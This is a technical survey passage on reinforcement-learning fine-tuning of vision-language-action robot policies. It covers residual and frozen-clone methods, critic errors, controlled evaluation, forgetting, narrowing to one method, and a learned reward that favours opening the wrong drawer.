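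### A compact summary of what the VLA model sees

A small network that processes camera images by itself lacks much of what a VLA model has learned about objects and scenes. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026), from Physical Intelligence, gives the small network some of that knowledge. It trains an encoder to compress the VLA model's internal representation into a single vector and a decoder to reconstruct the representation from that vector, so the vector must keep most of the information. It then freezes the encoder and the VLA model.

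A small policy receives this vector, the robot's joint or gripper positions and the VLA model's proposed chunk $\tilde a$. It outputs its own chunk $a$ and trains to minimize

$$-Q(s,a)+\beta\lVert a-\tilde a\rVert^2.$$

The second term pulls the policy toward the proposal, much as a KL penalty does, without setting a fixed limit on the change. If the critic's score rises with slope $g$ as one number in the chunk increases, the best change to that number is $g/(2\beta)$. Doubling $\beta$ halves the change, but a steep enough slope can still produce a large one. During training, the team sometimes leaves the proposal out of the policy's input so that the policy does not simply learn to copy it.

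The experiments covered four tasks that require precision, including driving a small screw and plugging in an Ethernet cable. The VLA model handled the easy parts, and during training a person decided when the small policy took over, usually for the hardest 5 to 20 seconds. After 15 minutes to 5 hours of practice data per task, the robot's success rate with the screw rose from 20% to 65%, and it completed the hardest phase of some tasks about three times as fast. In half the Ethernet attempts, the policy inserted the cable faster than the fastest human demonstration.

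Deciding when to hand over control is a separate problem. *Generalists Act, Specialists Intervene* (Zhu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate network to switch between a frozen VLA model and several small policies in the style of RL Token. On a real task of picking up and inserting a connector, this raised the success rate from 8.6% to 65.7%.

When Xu and colleagues compared their method with others on the Ethernet task, HIL-SERL and Xiao and colleagues' residual method learned poorly, although both had worked well in their own papers. Both choose one step at a time. At 50 steps per second, a 10-second phase contains 500 decisions, and the critic must pass a single reward back through all of them. Chunks of ten steps reduce this to 50 decisions. Correcting every step lets the robot react faster, but correcting chunks makes it easier to learn which decisions mattered, so the better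 choice depends on the robot's control rate and the length of the task.

### Why a critic trained on demonstrations misjudges new situations

A bad critic can still lower performance when the clone is frozen. Xiao and colleagues saw success fall at the start of practice, even though the VLA model never changed.

*FORCE* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) traces such drops to the critic's training data. Like the clone, a critic trained on demonstrations has to extrapolate when the robot's own mistakes lead to situations the demonstrations don't cover.

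A common precaution is to train the critic to give low scores to actions missing from the demonstrations. This keeps the critic from overrating those actions, but it can leave many scores far too low, which can make the policy worse once practice begins. Suppose the clone's usual action succeeds 70% of the time, but the critic scores it at 0.3. The robot then tries an action that succeeds 40% of the time, and the critic learns to score it correctly at 0.4. The worse action now has the higher score, so the policy shifts toward it.

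FORCE updates the policy instead of freezing it, and adds a warm-up stage before online practice. In this stage, the robot collects a small batch of its own attempts, and the critic trains on these together with the demonstrations. During online practice, the policy learns mainly from its own proposals that score at or above their average. On four simulated tasks, adding the warm-up stage cut the total practice needed to reach 80% success from 80,000 steps to 54,000.

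On six real tasks, a policy trained only by imitation averaged 45.0% success, while FORCE averaged 98.3% without human interventions. The average number of steps fell from 113 to 39, though fewer failed attempts may explain part of the drop.

Ankile and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues take similar precautions by recording attempts controlled mostly or entirely by the clone before the small network takes over.

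### Combining corrections, selection and human help

Dong and colleagues' EXPO-FT combines several of these ideas. π0.5 proposes several chunks, a small network adds a limited correction to each, and the robot carries out whichever original or corrected chunk scores highest. A person can step in during practice. Unlike the frozen designs, EXPO-FT also keeps training the VLA model with its usual imitation loss. If the model is too weak at the start, the team first trains it on demonstrations until it succeeds about 40% of the time.

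On eight tasks, including flipping a toy egg and putting a flower in a bottle, EXPO-FT's final policies succeeded in all 240 test attempts after an average of 19.1 minutes of practice data per task. The demonstration-trained models had averaged 20.5 successes in 30 attempts. A version of DAgger, which learned from human corrections but not from outcomes, averaged 22.1 and reduced successes on the pool shot from 23 to 14. Human corrections alone therefore do not explain EXPO-FT's results, although the comparison does not separate the effects of the method's other parts.

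### Robot time, reachable behavior and risk

| Design | Practice on the real robot | Actions it can reach | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual (Ankile and colleagues) | 15 to 76 minutes | Near the clone's | Early corrections make the clone worse |
| Noise (DSRL) | Under 50 attempts in the best case | Only those the clone can generate | No noise leads to a good action |
| Scoring (Q-Planning) | 100 attempts per task | Between the clone's proposals | Wrong scores, or a poor average |
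| RL Token | 15 minutes to 5 hours | Near the clone's, with no fixed limit | The critic pulls the policy toward a bad action |
| From scratch (HIL-SERL) | 1 to 2.5 hours of training | Any, in principle | Rough exploration, and failure with varied starts |
| EXPO-FT | 14 to 35 minutes | Near those of a clone that keeps learning | The clone's other skills may change |

The times are not directly comparable, because some count only the robot's movement. In the Ethernet experiment, five minutes of data on the hardest phase took about 40 minutes to collect. The times also exclude collecting the demonstrations used to train each clone, which took between one and ten hours per task for RL Token.

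Practice is safer with a frozen clone because most of each movement still comes from human examples. Ankile and colleagues found that policies trained without a clone became faster but too aggressive for a real robot. HIL-SERL needs a carefully designed low-level controller to keep random exploration safe.

All the frozen designs give up some capability for this safety, because a learner that only selects or nudges actions cannot go far beyond what the clone proposes. If 5% of a clone's proposals contain a suitable grasp, a set of 64 will include at least one about 96% of the time. If only 0.1% do, the chance is 6%. Giridhar and colleagues say their method cannot solve tasks for which the clone never generates a successful chunk. Ankile and colleagues likewise conclude that their method cannot discover fundamentally different strategies.

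Small changes to the frozen policy's actions can add up to new behavior. When the Ethernet plug caught on the edge of the port, the RL Token policy pressed and wiggled the plug until it slid in. No demonstration showed this, and the VLA model tended to back away and try again. The wiggle was a new way to finish a movement that the VLA model had already brought within millimeters of success. If the VLA model had approached the wrong port, the small policy would have had no successes to learn from.

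## Measuring what the outcome signal added

RL fine-tuning can raise a success rate by helping the policy make fewer mistakes, recover from mistakes more often, work faster, or use a strategy that the demonstrations did not contain. The success rate alone cannot show which of these happened, or whether better imitation would have produced the same gain.

### Four gains and a test for each

Let $m$ be the probability that an attempt includes a mistake that will ruin it unless the policy corrects it, and let $c$ be the probability that the policy does correct it. Then

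$$P(\text{success}) = (1-m) + m\,c.$$

Suppose a clone makes such a mistake in 60% of attempts and recovers from one in six, so it succeeds 50% of the time. Halving the number of mistakes raises success to 75%, and so does making as many mistakes but recovering from 58% of them. The two improved policies would score the same on a benchmark but behave very differently when someone bumps the table.

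Speed matters because most tests count an attempt as a failure if it runs out of time, even if it was going well. A new strategy can look like any of the other gains. For example, SimpleVLA-RL's policy avoided failed grips by pushing a can instead of grasping it, which looks like making fewer mistakes.

| Gain | Test |
|---|---|
| Fewer mistakes | Run both policies from the same normal starts and record the first mistake in each attempt |
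| Recovery | Start both policies from the same disturbed states, or disturb both in the same way during the task |
| Speed | Time the successful attempts in scenes where both policies succeed |
| New strategies | Compare the successful paths with the demonstrated ones and count those that use a different method |

A final score does not show where an attempt first went wrong. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, trained a robot arm to move a chess king between named squares and recorded whether it touched, gripped, lifted and placed the piece. The cloned policy toppled the king in about a third of the simulated attempts. A team could use these records to check whether later training reduced the toppling or improved some other step.

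The speed test uses only scenes where both policies succeed. A better policy also succeeds in harder scenes, which take longer and raise its average time. Suppose a clone needs 10 seconds in easy scenes and always fails in hard ones. A new policy that needs 9 seconds in easy scenes and 20 in equally many hard ones averages 14.5 seconds per success, although it is faster than the clone in the easy scenes. Throughput, RECAP's main measure, does not isolate speed either.

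Shorter attempts are also weak evidence of a new strategy. *VLA Model Post-Training via Action-Chunked PPO and Self Behavior Cloning* (2025) reports shorter attempts after reinforcement learning and suggests that the policy may have found better strategies than the demonstrated ones. But a policy can also save time by following the demonstrated path with fewer pauses. A team can measure how much a new strategy contributes by blocking it. For example, a low barrier in front of the pot would stop the robot from pushing the can, and the drop in success would show how much the policy relied on pushing.

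### Starting from a mistake

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RECOVER*, built a recovery test from the failures of six policies on the LIBERO tasks. A vision-language model found the moment when each failed attempt went wrong, and the team saved the simulator's state from that moment. The resulting 2,178 starting scenes have four levels of difficulty, from scenes where the robot only has to try again to scenes where it has to clear away something unrelated to the task that now blocks it.

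Depending on the suite, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 94.5% to 98.4% of attempts from normal starts but in 15.6% to 32.6% of attempts from the saved failures. On the largest suite, none of the six policies succeeded in any scene at the hardest level. The team also recorded 3,184 human demonstrations of recovery. Adding them to the training data raised OpenVLA-OFT's recovery rates by only 0.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

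Recovery rates fell as the policies carried out longer chunks of actions between observations, even though acting in chunks often raises ordinary success rates. None of the six policies had RL fine-tuning, so the benchmark results do not yet show whether outcome training improves recovery.

A before-and-after test also needs fairly chosen starting states. If they all come from the clone's failed attempts, they leave out the mistakes it recovered from, which makes the test harder for the clone than for the new policy. A fairer set would include mistakes by both policies, whether or not the attempt later succeeded.

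The other kind of recovery test disturbs the robot during the task. In *RePO-VLA* (2026), the simulator holds the gripper open for about a second just as the robot begins to grasp. π0.5 then succeeded in about 15% of attempts, while the paper's own method succeeded in 37% in tidy scenes and 43% in randomized ones. But π0.5 had trained only on clean, successful demonstrations, so different training data may explain part of the gap. For game-playing agents, held-out opponents such as AlphaStar's provide a similar test, because they put the agent in situations it would not reach in its usual training games.

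### New appearances, instructions and movements

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, compared imitation and reinforcement learning under many kinds of change. They trained OpenVLA to put an object on a plate in the ManiSkill simulator, using 16 objects, 16 table surfaces and varied positions.

A motion-planning program produced up to 64,000 demonstrations for imitation. Performance stopped improving at about 16,000, so the clone in the comparison was trained on that many. The RL policy started from 140 demonstrations and then trained with PPO for about 42 hours on one GPU. It earned a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the correct object and 1 for placing it. The initial demonstrations roughly halved the practice needed, but PPO reached a similar level without them.

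The table shows average success over three random seeds, and how much of its normal success rate each policy kept when the scene changed.

| Change | Clone | RL policy | Clone kept | RL policy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 93.8% | | |
| *Appearance* | | | | |
| New table surface | 71.9% | 84.4% | 92% | 90% |
| Strong texture over objects and arm | 55.7% | 63.0% | 71% | 67% |
| Strong texture over the whole image | 50.5% | 66.7% | 65% | 71% |
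| *Objects and instructions* | | | | |
| New object | 45.3% | 71.4% | 58% | 76% |
| Choice of two new objects | 29.7% | 57.8% | 38% | 62% |
| New receptacle | 61.5% | 75.0% | 79% | 80% |
| Extra receptacle as a distraction | 67.2% | 81.2% | 86% | 87% |
| Choice of two new receptacles | 45.8% | 59.9% | 59% | 64% |
| Reworded instruction | 67.2% | 89.1% | 86% | 95% |
| *Execution* | | | | |
| New object and plate positions | 56.8% | 80.7% | 73% | 86% |
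| New starting pose for the arm | 33.9% | 79.7% | 43% | 85% |
| Object moved during the attempt | 28.6% | 74.5% | 37% | 79% |

The RL policy had the higher success rate in every test, but it already led by almost 16 points when nothing changed, so the last two columns are more informative about robustness. (The paper's text describes the two policies as comparable when nothing changed, but its results do not support this.) Reinforcement learning gave no consistent protection against changes in appearance, and little against new or distracting receptacles. Liu, Gao and colleagues suggest that neither kind of training made the policy robust to visual changes beyond the variety of tables seen in training. With the strong texture over the objects and arm, the RL policy grasped the correct object slightly less often than the clone, 80.2% against 83.9%.

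The largest gains came when the arm started in a new pose or the object moved. When the simulator moved the object to a random place at the fifth step, the clone grasped it in 57.3% of attempts and the RL policy in 89.1%. This test measures how well a policy responds to an outside disturbance, which is related to recovering from its own mistakes but not the same. The team also showed examples in which the RL policy recovers from a failed grasp and the clone carries on as if the grasp had succeeded, but did not count how often this happened.

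The clone grasped new objects in 81.8% of attempts and the RL policy in 87.5%, a gap of about 6 points, but their success rates differed by 26 points. Most of the clone's extra failures therefore came after the grasp. In one example, it kept trying to grasp an object it was already holding.

The comparison also included the arm's paths. During training, the RL policy moved the arm through a wider area and used more gripper angles than the clone, which stayed near the planner's paths. Random exploration produces some of this variety, so it is evidence of a new strategy only if it also appears in the finished policy's successful attempts.

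Adding more demonstrations of the same kind had stopped helping, so a shortage of them cannot explain the result. The RL policy overtook the clone on new objects and tables after about 400,000 steps of practice, not far above the roughly 315,000 steps in the 16,000 demonstrations. But the planner's demonstrations may have contained almost no recoveries from mistakes. Because the planner was a program, it could also have labeled the situations the clone reached, as in DAgger. The study did not include that comparison, and it covered only one type of task, in simulation.

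Reinforcement learning may help less when training always uses the same scenes. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) tested π0.5 before and after PPO on LIBERO. On tests that swapped objects or changed the task, success stayed within 4 points of its level before PPO. In a fixed scene, a policy can earn the full reward by repeating a memorized movement, so the reward does not favor a policy that follows the instruction.

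### Pairing the attempts

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *FluxVLA Engine*, tested a small VLA model, SmolVLA, before and after PPO on ten RoboTwin tasks. They trained a separate policy for each task, always from the same clone. In testing, the clone and the RL policy faced the same 100 scenes per task and used the same random noise to generate actions. Average success rose from 45.9% to 61.3%. The 1,000 pairs divide as follows:

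| | RL policy succeeded | RL policy failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Clone succeeded** | 382 | 77 |
| **Clone failed** | 231 | 310 |

The policy gained 231 successes and lost 77, for a net gain of 154. Pairing makes this gain easier to measure, because scenes that are easy or hard for both policies cancel out. With $g$ gains and $l$ losses in $n$ pairs, the standard error of the difference is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{g+l-\frac{(g-l)^2}{n}},$$

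which is 1.7 percentage points here. The team's own calculation gave a 95% confidence interval of 12.2 to 18.6 points for the improvement. If the two policies had faced unrelated scenes, the standard error would have been 2.2 points, and reaching the same precision would have taken about 1,700 attempts per policy instead of 1,000.

In these pairs, the RL policy also failed in 17% of the scenes where the clone had succeeded. Some of these failures may be luck, since a small change in one movement can decide whether a grasp holds. Running the clone again with different noise would show how many of its successes turn into failures without further training. If 77 did, the RL policy's failures would not be evidence of lost skill.

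Someone could look for the four kinds of improvement in the 231 gains by watching both recordings of each scene and noting whether the RL policy avoided the clone's mistake, corrected it, finished sooner or used another method. Li, Mao and colleagues did not report such a breakdown.

In the second experiment, on LIBERO's ten long tasks, average success rose from 66.2% to 71.0% after 20 rounds of PPO and 76.2% after 40, then fell to 74.2% after 60. The fall is 10 attempts out of 500, which could be chance, but training past 40 rounds did not help. A team that picks the best of several checkpoints by their scores on the test scenes will tend to overstate its result. Choosing the checkpoint on separate scenes avoids this.

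Pairing also doesn't remove the effect of luck in training. Both experiments used one random seed, so the confidence intervals apply only to these policies, not to what a second training run would produce. The survey *Parallels Between VLA Model Post-Training and Human Motor Learning* (Xiang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites fluctuations in success rate of more than 30% from such random variation.

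### Rare, hard cases in driving

An average can also hide a gain that occurs only in unusual situations. In an early example from the self-driving car company Waymo, *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) trained driving policies on more than 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco. Their method, BC-SAC, combined the cloning loss with a reward that penalized getting too close to other vehicles or the edge of the road. They used a classifier to rank scenes by the risk of a collision or near miss, and measured how often each policy crashed or left the road.

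| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

The most useful comparison is with closed-loop imitation, which trains the policy to drive like a human in simulation. The policy practices in situations that its own driving creates, but it isn't rewarded for outcomes. Over all scenes, closed-loop imitation accounts for the whole improvement on cloning, and BC-SAC did slightly worse. In the hardest 1%, closed-loop imitation removed about a quarter of cloning's failures, and adding the reward removed 38% of the rest. A gain of 1.6 points in 1% of scenes changes the overall average by less than 0.02 points, so finding it required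 testing those scenes separately.

Part of the gain may come from cautious driving, since BC-SAC covered less distance and so had fewer chances to crash. But the simulator may also have exaggerated BC-SAC's failures, because the other cars repeated their recorded movements and could not react. The team examined 40 BC-SAC failures and found 15 in which the policy collided because it had departed from the original human driving and another car did not adjust. This happened in only 6 of 40 failures under closed-loop imitation.

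### What changes inside the network

Another way to study what reinforcement learning added is to look at which weights it changed. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* compares flow-based VLA models before and after PPO. The changes were most concentrated in the timestep modules of the action-generating network. These modules receive neither the camera image nor the instruction, only how far the model has progressed in refining noise into actions. In π0.5 they hold about 28% of that network's weights.

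The researchers tested how much these changes mattered by building hybrid policies that kept the RL-trained weights in one part of the network and restored the pre-RL weights elsewhere.

| Model and benchmark | Before RL | RL weights in the timestep modules only | RL weights everywhere else | Full RL policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 87.7% | 95.1% | 90.5% | 96.5% |
| π0.5, ManiSkill | 42.2% | 87.5% | 49.4% | 89.1% |
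| π0.5, MetaWorld | 42.8% | 69.6% | 54.6% | 69.2% |
| π0.5, CALVIN | 61.8% | 87.0% | 62.7% | 87.7% |
| GR00T N1.5, LIBERO | 54.4% | 61.3% | 57.9% | 90.3% |

For π0.5, the timestep modules alone kept nearly all of the gain. Their output does not depend on what the robot sees, so reinforcement learning mostly adjusted how the network turned existing knowledge into movement and did not need to teach it to recognize new things. In a related test, the directions in which the modules' output had shifted could be used to predict whether an attempt would succeed, even from the policy's internal activity before reinforcement learning. The clone therefore already contained information related to success.

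This does not rule out new strategies. The same internal shift can have different effects in different scenes, because later layers combine it with the image and instruction. GR00T N1.5 is also an exception, since neither set of changes helped much without the other.

Reinforcement learning also changed the timestep modules almost entirely along a few directions, whereas ordinary cloning changed them along hundreds. Cloning produced the same pattern as reinforcement learning when restricted to the refinement steps that reinforcement learning had used. The pattern therefore comes from which steps the training covers, and success tests are still needed to measure what the reward added.

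### Controls for a fair comparison

A before-and-after test shows that further training helped. Attributing the gain to outcomes requires comparison policies that received other kinds of further training.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Train the clone fully, with a well-chosen schedule | The clone had not finished learning |
| Add more demonstrations | The clone had too few examples |
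| Add human corrections, as in DAgger | The policy needed examples from its own situations |
| Clone the policy's own successes | Selecting successes is enough, without learning from failures |
| Repeat the training with several random seeds | One run was lucky |

Kripner and Straka's chess experiments show how much the first control can matter. With 10,000 demonstrations, a clone succeeded in 49% of attempts when the learning rate stayed constant to the end of training, and in 60% when the rate fell to zero over the last tenth. Choosing the clone by its loss on held-out demonstrations would have been even worse. With 100 demonstrations, the policy never succeeded at the point in training where that loss was lowest. By the end of training, the loss had more than doubled, but success had risen to 10%. A team that chose its clone by held-out loss could easily mistake ordinary further learning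 for an effect of rewards.

With the same amount of training, more demonstrations also raised success in these experiments, from 8% with the smallest data set to 48% with the larger ones. *VLA Model Post-Training via Action-Chunked PPO and Self Behavior Cloning* directly compares adding demonstrations with adding reinforcement learning on the MetaWorld benchmark. Cloning reached 70% with 10 demonstrations and 89% with 100, while 10 demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning reached 93%. Reinforcement learning therefore added 23 points to the 10-demonstration clone's score, bringing it 4 points above that of the 100-demonstration clone.

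Human corrections can also account for a large share of the gain. In the fleet experiment with 96 robots, they produced almost three-quarters of the total gain before reinforcement learning on outcomes began.

Cloning the policy's own successes already uses the outcome to select them, so comparing a more complicated method with this baseline tests whether the method adds anything to that selection. A control without outcome information would clone the same number of attempts chosen at random. On average, that teaches the policy to do what it already does, so any gain would have to come from the extra training.

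Kripner and Straka tried several ways to learn from the policy's own attempts and compared each with plain cloning for the same number of updates. They cloned the successes, marked actions as better or worse in the style of RECAP, had a program correct mistakes, and trained a small residual network with PPO. None of these methods measurably improved on plain cloning over 1,000 fixed test attempts. The policies trained with marks did learn from them, since one succeeded in 30% of attempts when given the "better" mark and 24% when given the "worse" mark. But even with the "better" mark, it only matched plain cloning.

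The experiment covered one task with one training run per setting, and each success rate has a margin of error of about 3 points, so small gains could have gone unnoticed. The tested version of RECAP also lacked the original's pretraining with marks and its human corrections. Still, the result is a warning that a given method may fail to turn outcome labels into better behavior.

### Does better imitation catch up?

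Some evidence suggests that improving imitation is more worthwhile than adding reinforcement learning. Xiang and colleagues collected published LIBERO results up to August 2025. The two RL-tuned models with complete results averaged 93.6% and 81.0%, while the best model trained by supervised learning reached 98.1%.

The ranked models differ in many ways besides training method. The best supervised model also used three-dimensional information about the scene, and the weaker RL-tuned model, VLA-RL, started from the original OpenVLA. The comparison that most clearly favors imitation is between VLA-RL and OpenVLA-OFT, which both started from that model. Reinforcement learning raised OpenVLA's average by 4.5 points, whereas OpenVLA-OFT gained 18 points from predicting chunks of continuous actions and other design changes. For someone with the original OpenVLA in 2025, improving the imitation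 was the better first step.

Reinforcement learning still helps after the clone has been improved. When SimpleVLA-RL started from a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on the full set of demonstrations, it removed about nine-tenths of that model's failures. LIBERO's ordinary tests also start from scenes much like those in the demonstrations, where imitation should do best.

The case for training on outcomes is stronger outside those conditions. In the pick-and-place study, tens of thousands of extra demonstrations did not help, and the RL policy's advantage was largest when the arm or object was in an unexpected position. In driving, closed-loop imitation matched outcome training on average but not in the most dangerous scenes. Both results suggest that better imitation can match outcome training only where the demonstrations cover the test situations.

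Imitation might close some of the remaining gap if people also demonstrated how to handle the unusual situations. The recovery demonstrations for LIBERO-Recover helped only a little, but Xiao and colleagues' robot learned to free a cube from a corner by imitating suitable recordings produced by reinforcement learning. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the gains in the pick-and-place study required far more training resources than imitation did. A fair comparison would give both methods the same resources and let imitation use its share for demonstrations that start from the clone's own failures.

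## How RL fine-tuning goes wrong and how it shows

During RL fine-tuning, a policy can lose skills it will need later, come to rely on a single method, or earn reward without doing the task. These problems often don't show up in the success rate on the training tasks, which can even rise while they get worse.

### Skills that decay before the policy needs them

Suppose a robot arm can already pick up objects, and its new task is to open a drawer and take something out. Early in training, it practices only in front of a closed drawer. The updates change weights that the picking skill also uses, and no attempt gets as far as picking something up, so training doesn't correct the damage. By the time the arm can open the drawer, it has forgotten how to pick things up.

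Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, measured this in games and simulated robot tasks. One game was NetHack, in which the player explores randomly generated dungeons. The clone had learned from 115 billion steps of play by a rule-based bot, AutoAscend. It scored just over 5,000 points and rarely left the first level. Plain RL fine-tuning made it worse, and it never recovered. With a penalty for departing from the clone, it scored over 10,000, twice the previous best for a neural network. The penalty was

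$$L_{\text{keep}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\left[\sum_a \pi_{\text{clone}}(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{clone}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}\right].$$

This KL penalty reverses the usual order of the clone and the policy, so it is largest when the policy stops taking actions the clone often took.

The results depend heavily on the choice of situations $D$. In the kickstarting method, $D$ is the set of situations the policy currently reaches. This gave the best NetHack score but did poorly at preserving the clone's skill at a box-pushing puzzle deeper in the dungeon, which the policy did not reach early in training. In the replay method, $D$ is a stored set of situations from the earlier training, so the policy keeps training on skills it cannot yet use.

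Replay worked better for a robot that had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push another object around a wall. The policy started with only the last two skills. With replay, it completed all four stages in 80% of attempts, or about 95% per stage if all are equally hard. Without protection against forgetting, it did no better than a policy trained from scratch, and its success at the final stage fell to zero within 100,000 steps. Kickstarting failed here because it also pulled the policy toward the old network's actions in the first two stages, which that network had never learned.

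This kind of forgetting does not show in the overall score until the policy reaches the later situations. Wołczyk and colleagues found it by starting test attempts in those situations, for example at the point where AutoAscend had first entered the fourth level.

### Why reinforcement learning can also forget less

Newer results seem to contradict this. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained models on a new task with either supervised learning or reinforcement learning (GRPO without a KL penalty), then tested their old skills. They ran three experiments with language models and one with the robot model OpenVLA, which learned to pick up a can and was then tested on opening and closing drawers. When both methods performed similarly on the new task, reinforcement learning left old skills nearly intact, while supervised learning damaged them.

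A small experiment suggests why reinforcement learning changes a network less than supervised training does. A network was shown a handwritten digit and had to name any even digit if it was even, or any odd digit if it was odd. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 4 and 8 were all correct. Supervised training pushes the network toward whichever answer the labels contain, even if the network gave that answer a low probability. Reinforcement learning rewards any correct answer the network already gives.

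The KL divergence between the old and new policies, measured only on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in this experiment and 71% in the language models. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose labels that required the smallest possible change to the policy, supervised learning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

The more often a policy already succeeds, the less it has to change to succeed every time. If it succeeds with probability $p$, the nearest policy that always succeeds keeps the successful actions in the same proportions and drops the rest. Its divergence from the original is $\log(1/p)$, which is 0.69 for a policy that succeeds half the time and 3.0 for one that succeeds 5% of the time. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that an idealized form of policy-gradient training ends at this nearest policy.

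RL can reduce forgetting even without an outcome reward. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Lived Robots*, had a VLA model sample its own actions in recorded situations and rewarded it for staying close to the demonstrated ones. As the model learned new LIBERO-Goal tasks, it lost an average of 3.1 percentage points on earlier tasks, compared with 25.2 under supervised training. On a real robot, the losses were 6.1 and 18.3 points. Both methods also replayed a few old demonstrations. The difference seems to come from learning from actions to which the model already assigns high probability.

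Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, trained OpenVLA-OFT with GRPO on one LIBERO-Spatial task after another, with no access to earlier tasks. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a compact correction to them. The model forgot almost nothing. Changing any one ingredient ruined the result:

| Training | Final success on all trained tasks | Average loss on earlier tasks | Success on tasks it never trained on |
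|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with LoRA | 81.2% | 0.3 points | 57.1% |
| Supervised learning instead of GRPO | 29.9% | 78.7 points | 1.1% |
| GRPO without LoRA | 7.3% | 40.9 points | 0% |
| GRPO with a small network | 13.1% | 11.4 points | 0% |

The small network's loss of 11.4 points looks mild, probably because it had learned so little that it had little to lose.

These results help explain how both findings can be true, since reinforcement learning can forget less than supervised learning and still forget too much. Wołczyk and colleagues did not study LoRA or networks with more than a billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues found that forgetting returned when they removed either LoRA or the large model. The robot in the four-stage task also had more to learn. It had to acquire two skills from scratch, while OpenVLA-OFT already succeeded in about 57% of attempts before practice. A useful test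 would be to train a large model with LoRA on a task whose first half it cannot yet do.

Supervised learning also has a simple remedy for forgetting. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), π0 lost about 70 points on earlier tasks after cloning LIBERO-Object tasks in sequence. Mixing in about a fifth of the old data eliminated the loss. A team that has kept its demonstrations therefore does not need reinforcement learning just to prevent forgetting.

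### Narrowing to one way of succeeding

Reinforcement learning can also make a policy abandon methods that work. Suppose a policy chooses among separate methods by giving each a score, which it converts to a probability $p_i$. If method $i$ earns reward $R_i$ and the average reward is $J$, the policy gradient raises that method's score in proportion to

$$p_i\,(R_i-J).$$

Suppose a policy grasps an object from above 60% of the time and from the side 10% of the time, and both grasps always work. The other 30% of attempts fail, so $J=0.7$. The score for grasping from above rises at a rate of $0.6\times0.3=0.18$, while the score for grasping from the side rises at $0.1\times0.3=0.03$. The policy therefore increasingly favors grasping from above, although it works no better than grasping from the side. Random variation in which attempts the policy samples can widen the gap further.

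The average success rate can improve while this happens. For example, a clone might succeed in 30% of attempts in every scene. If attempts are independent, it succeeds at least once in eight attempts in 94% of scenes. After training, the policy might always succeed in 70% of scenes and always fail in the rest. Its success rate has more than doubled, but it now solves only 70% of scenes in eight attempts. GRPO also stops learning, because no group of attempts contains both successes and failures.

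A policy that has narrowed to a favorite method is a poor guide for search, which may be why AlphaGo's clone proposed better moves for its search than the stronger RL policy did. In StarCraft II, Han and colleagues' main agent settled on one of two early attacks despite its KL penalty. To detect narrowing, a team can compare how often the policy succeeds in a single attempt with how often it succeeds at least once in eight, and count the different methods among the successes. Remedies include a KL penalty, more random sampling during practice, and opponents or starting scenes that defeat the favorite method.

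Concentrating on a few actions does the most harm when the reward is wrong. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) froze a robot's cloned policy and trained a selector to choose the policy's noise from 24 fixed sequences, much as in DSRL. With GRPO and a learned reward, the selector concentrated on the highest-scoring sequences. In both runs, the robot opened the wrong drawer more often and its success rate fell.

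### A reward that pays for the wrong drawer

In the main experiment, Luo and colleagues trained all the weights of the policy's action-generating network with PPO. The robot had to open the middle drawer. Robometer, a reward model that scores attempts from camera images and the instruction, supplied the reward. For comparison, other runs used the simulator's exact check of whether the drawer was open.

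| Reward | Change in success | Change in attempts that opened the wrong drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Exact check | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

The policy started with a 17.2% success rate and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1% of attempts. On a real robot arm, policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of attempts, compared with 8.3% before reinforcement learning and 10.0% after training with the exact check.

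Neither the success rate, which rose steadily, nor a test of the reward model's overall accuracy would have revealed the problem. Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but most failures were attempts in which little happened, which are easy to recognize. When the failure was a wrongly opened drawer, the success scored higher only 54% of the time.

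The mathematics of the KL penalty explains why both outcomes grew. With penalty weight $\beta$, the best policy gives each attempt $\tau$ a probability proportional to $\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $r$ is the reward. If the penalty is strong, the probability of an outcome $c$ changes according to

$$\frac{\partial \log p(c)}{\partial(1/\beta)} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r\mid c]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r].$$

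Training makes an outcome more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts. Robometer's average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts, so training favored wrong-drawer failures almost as much as successes.

A team can apply this rule before training because it needs only attempts by the starting policy. The team labels the attempts that acted on the wrong object, then compares the average reward of those attempts with that of the attempts they could replace. Luo and colleagues tested the rule on a second task, stacking a red cube next to a similar decoy. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy mainly replaced stacking the right cube. They predicted trouble in one of three arrangements. Stacks of the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two.

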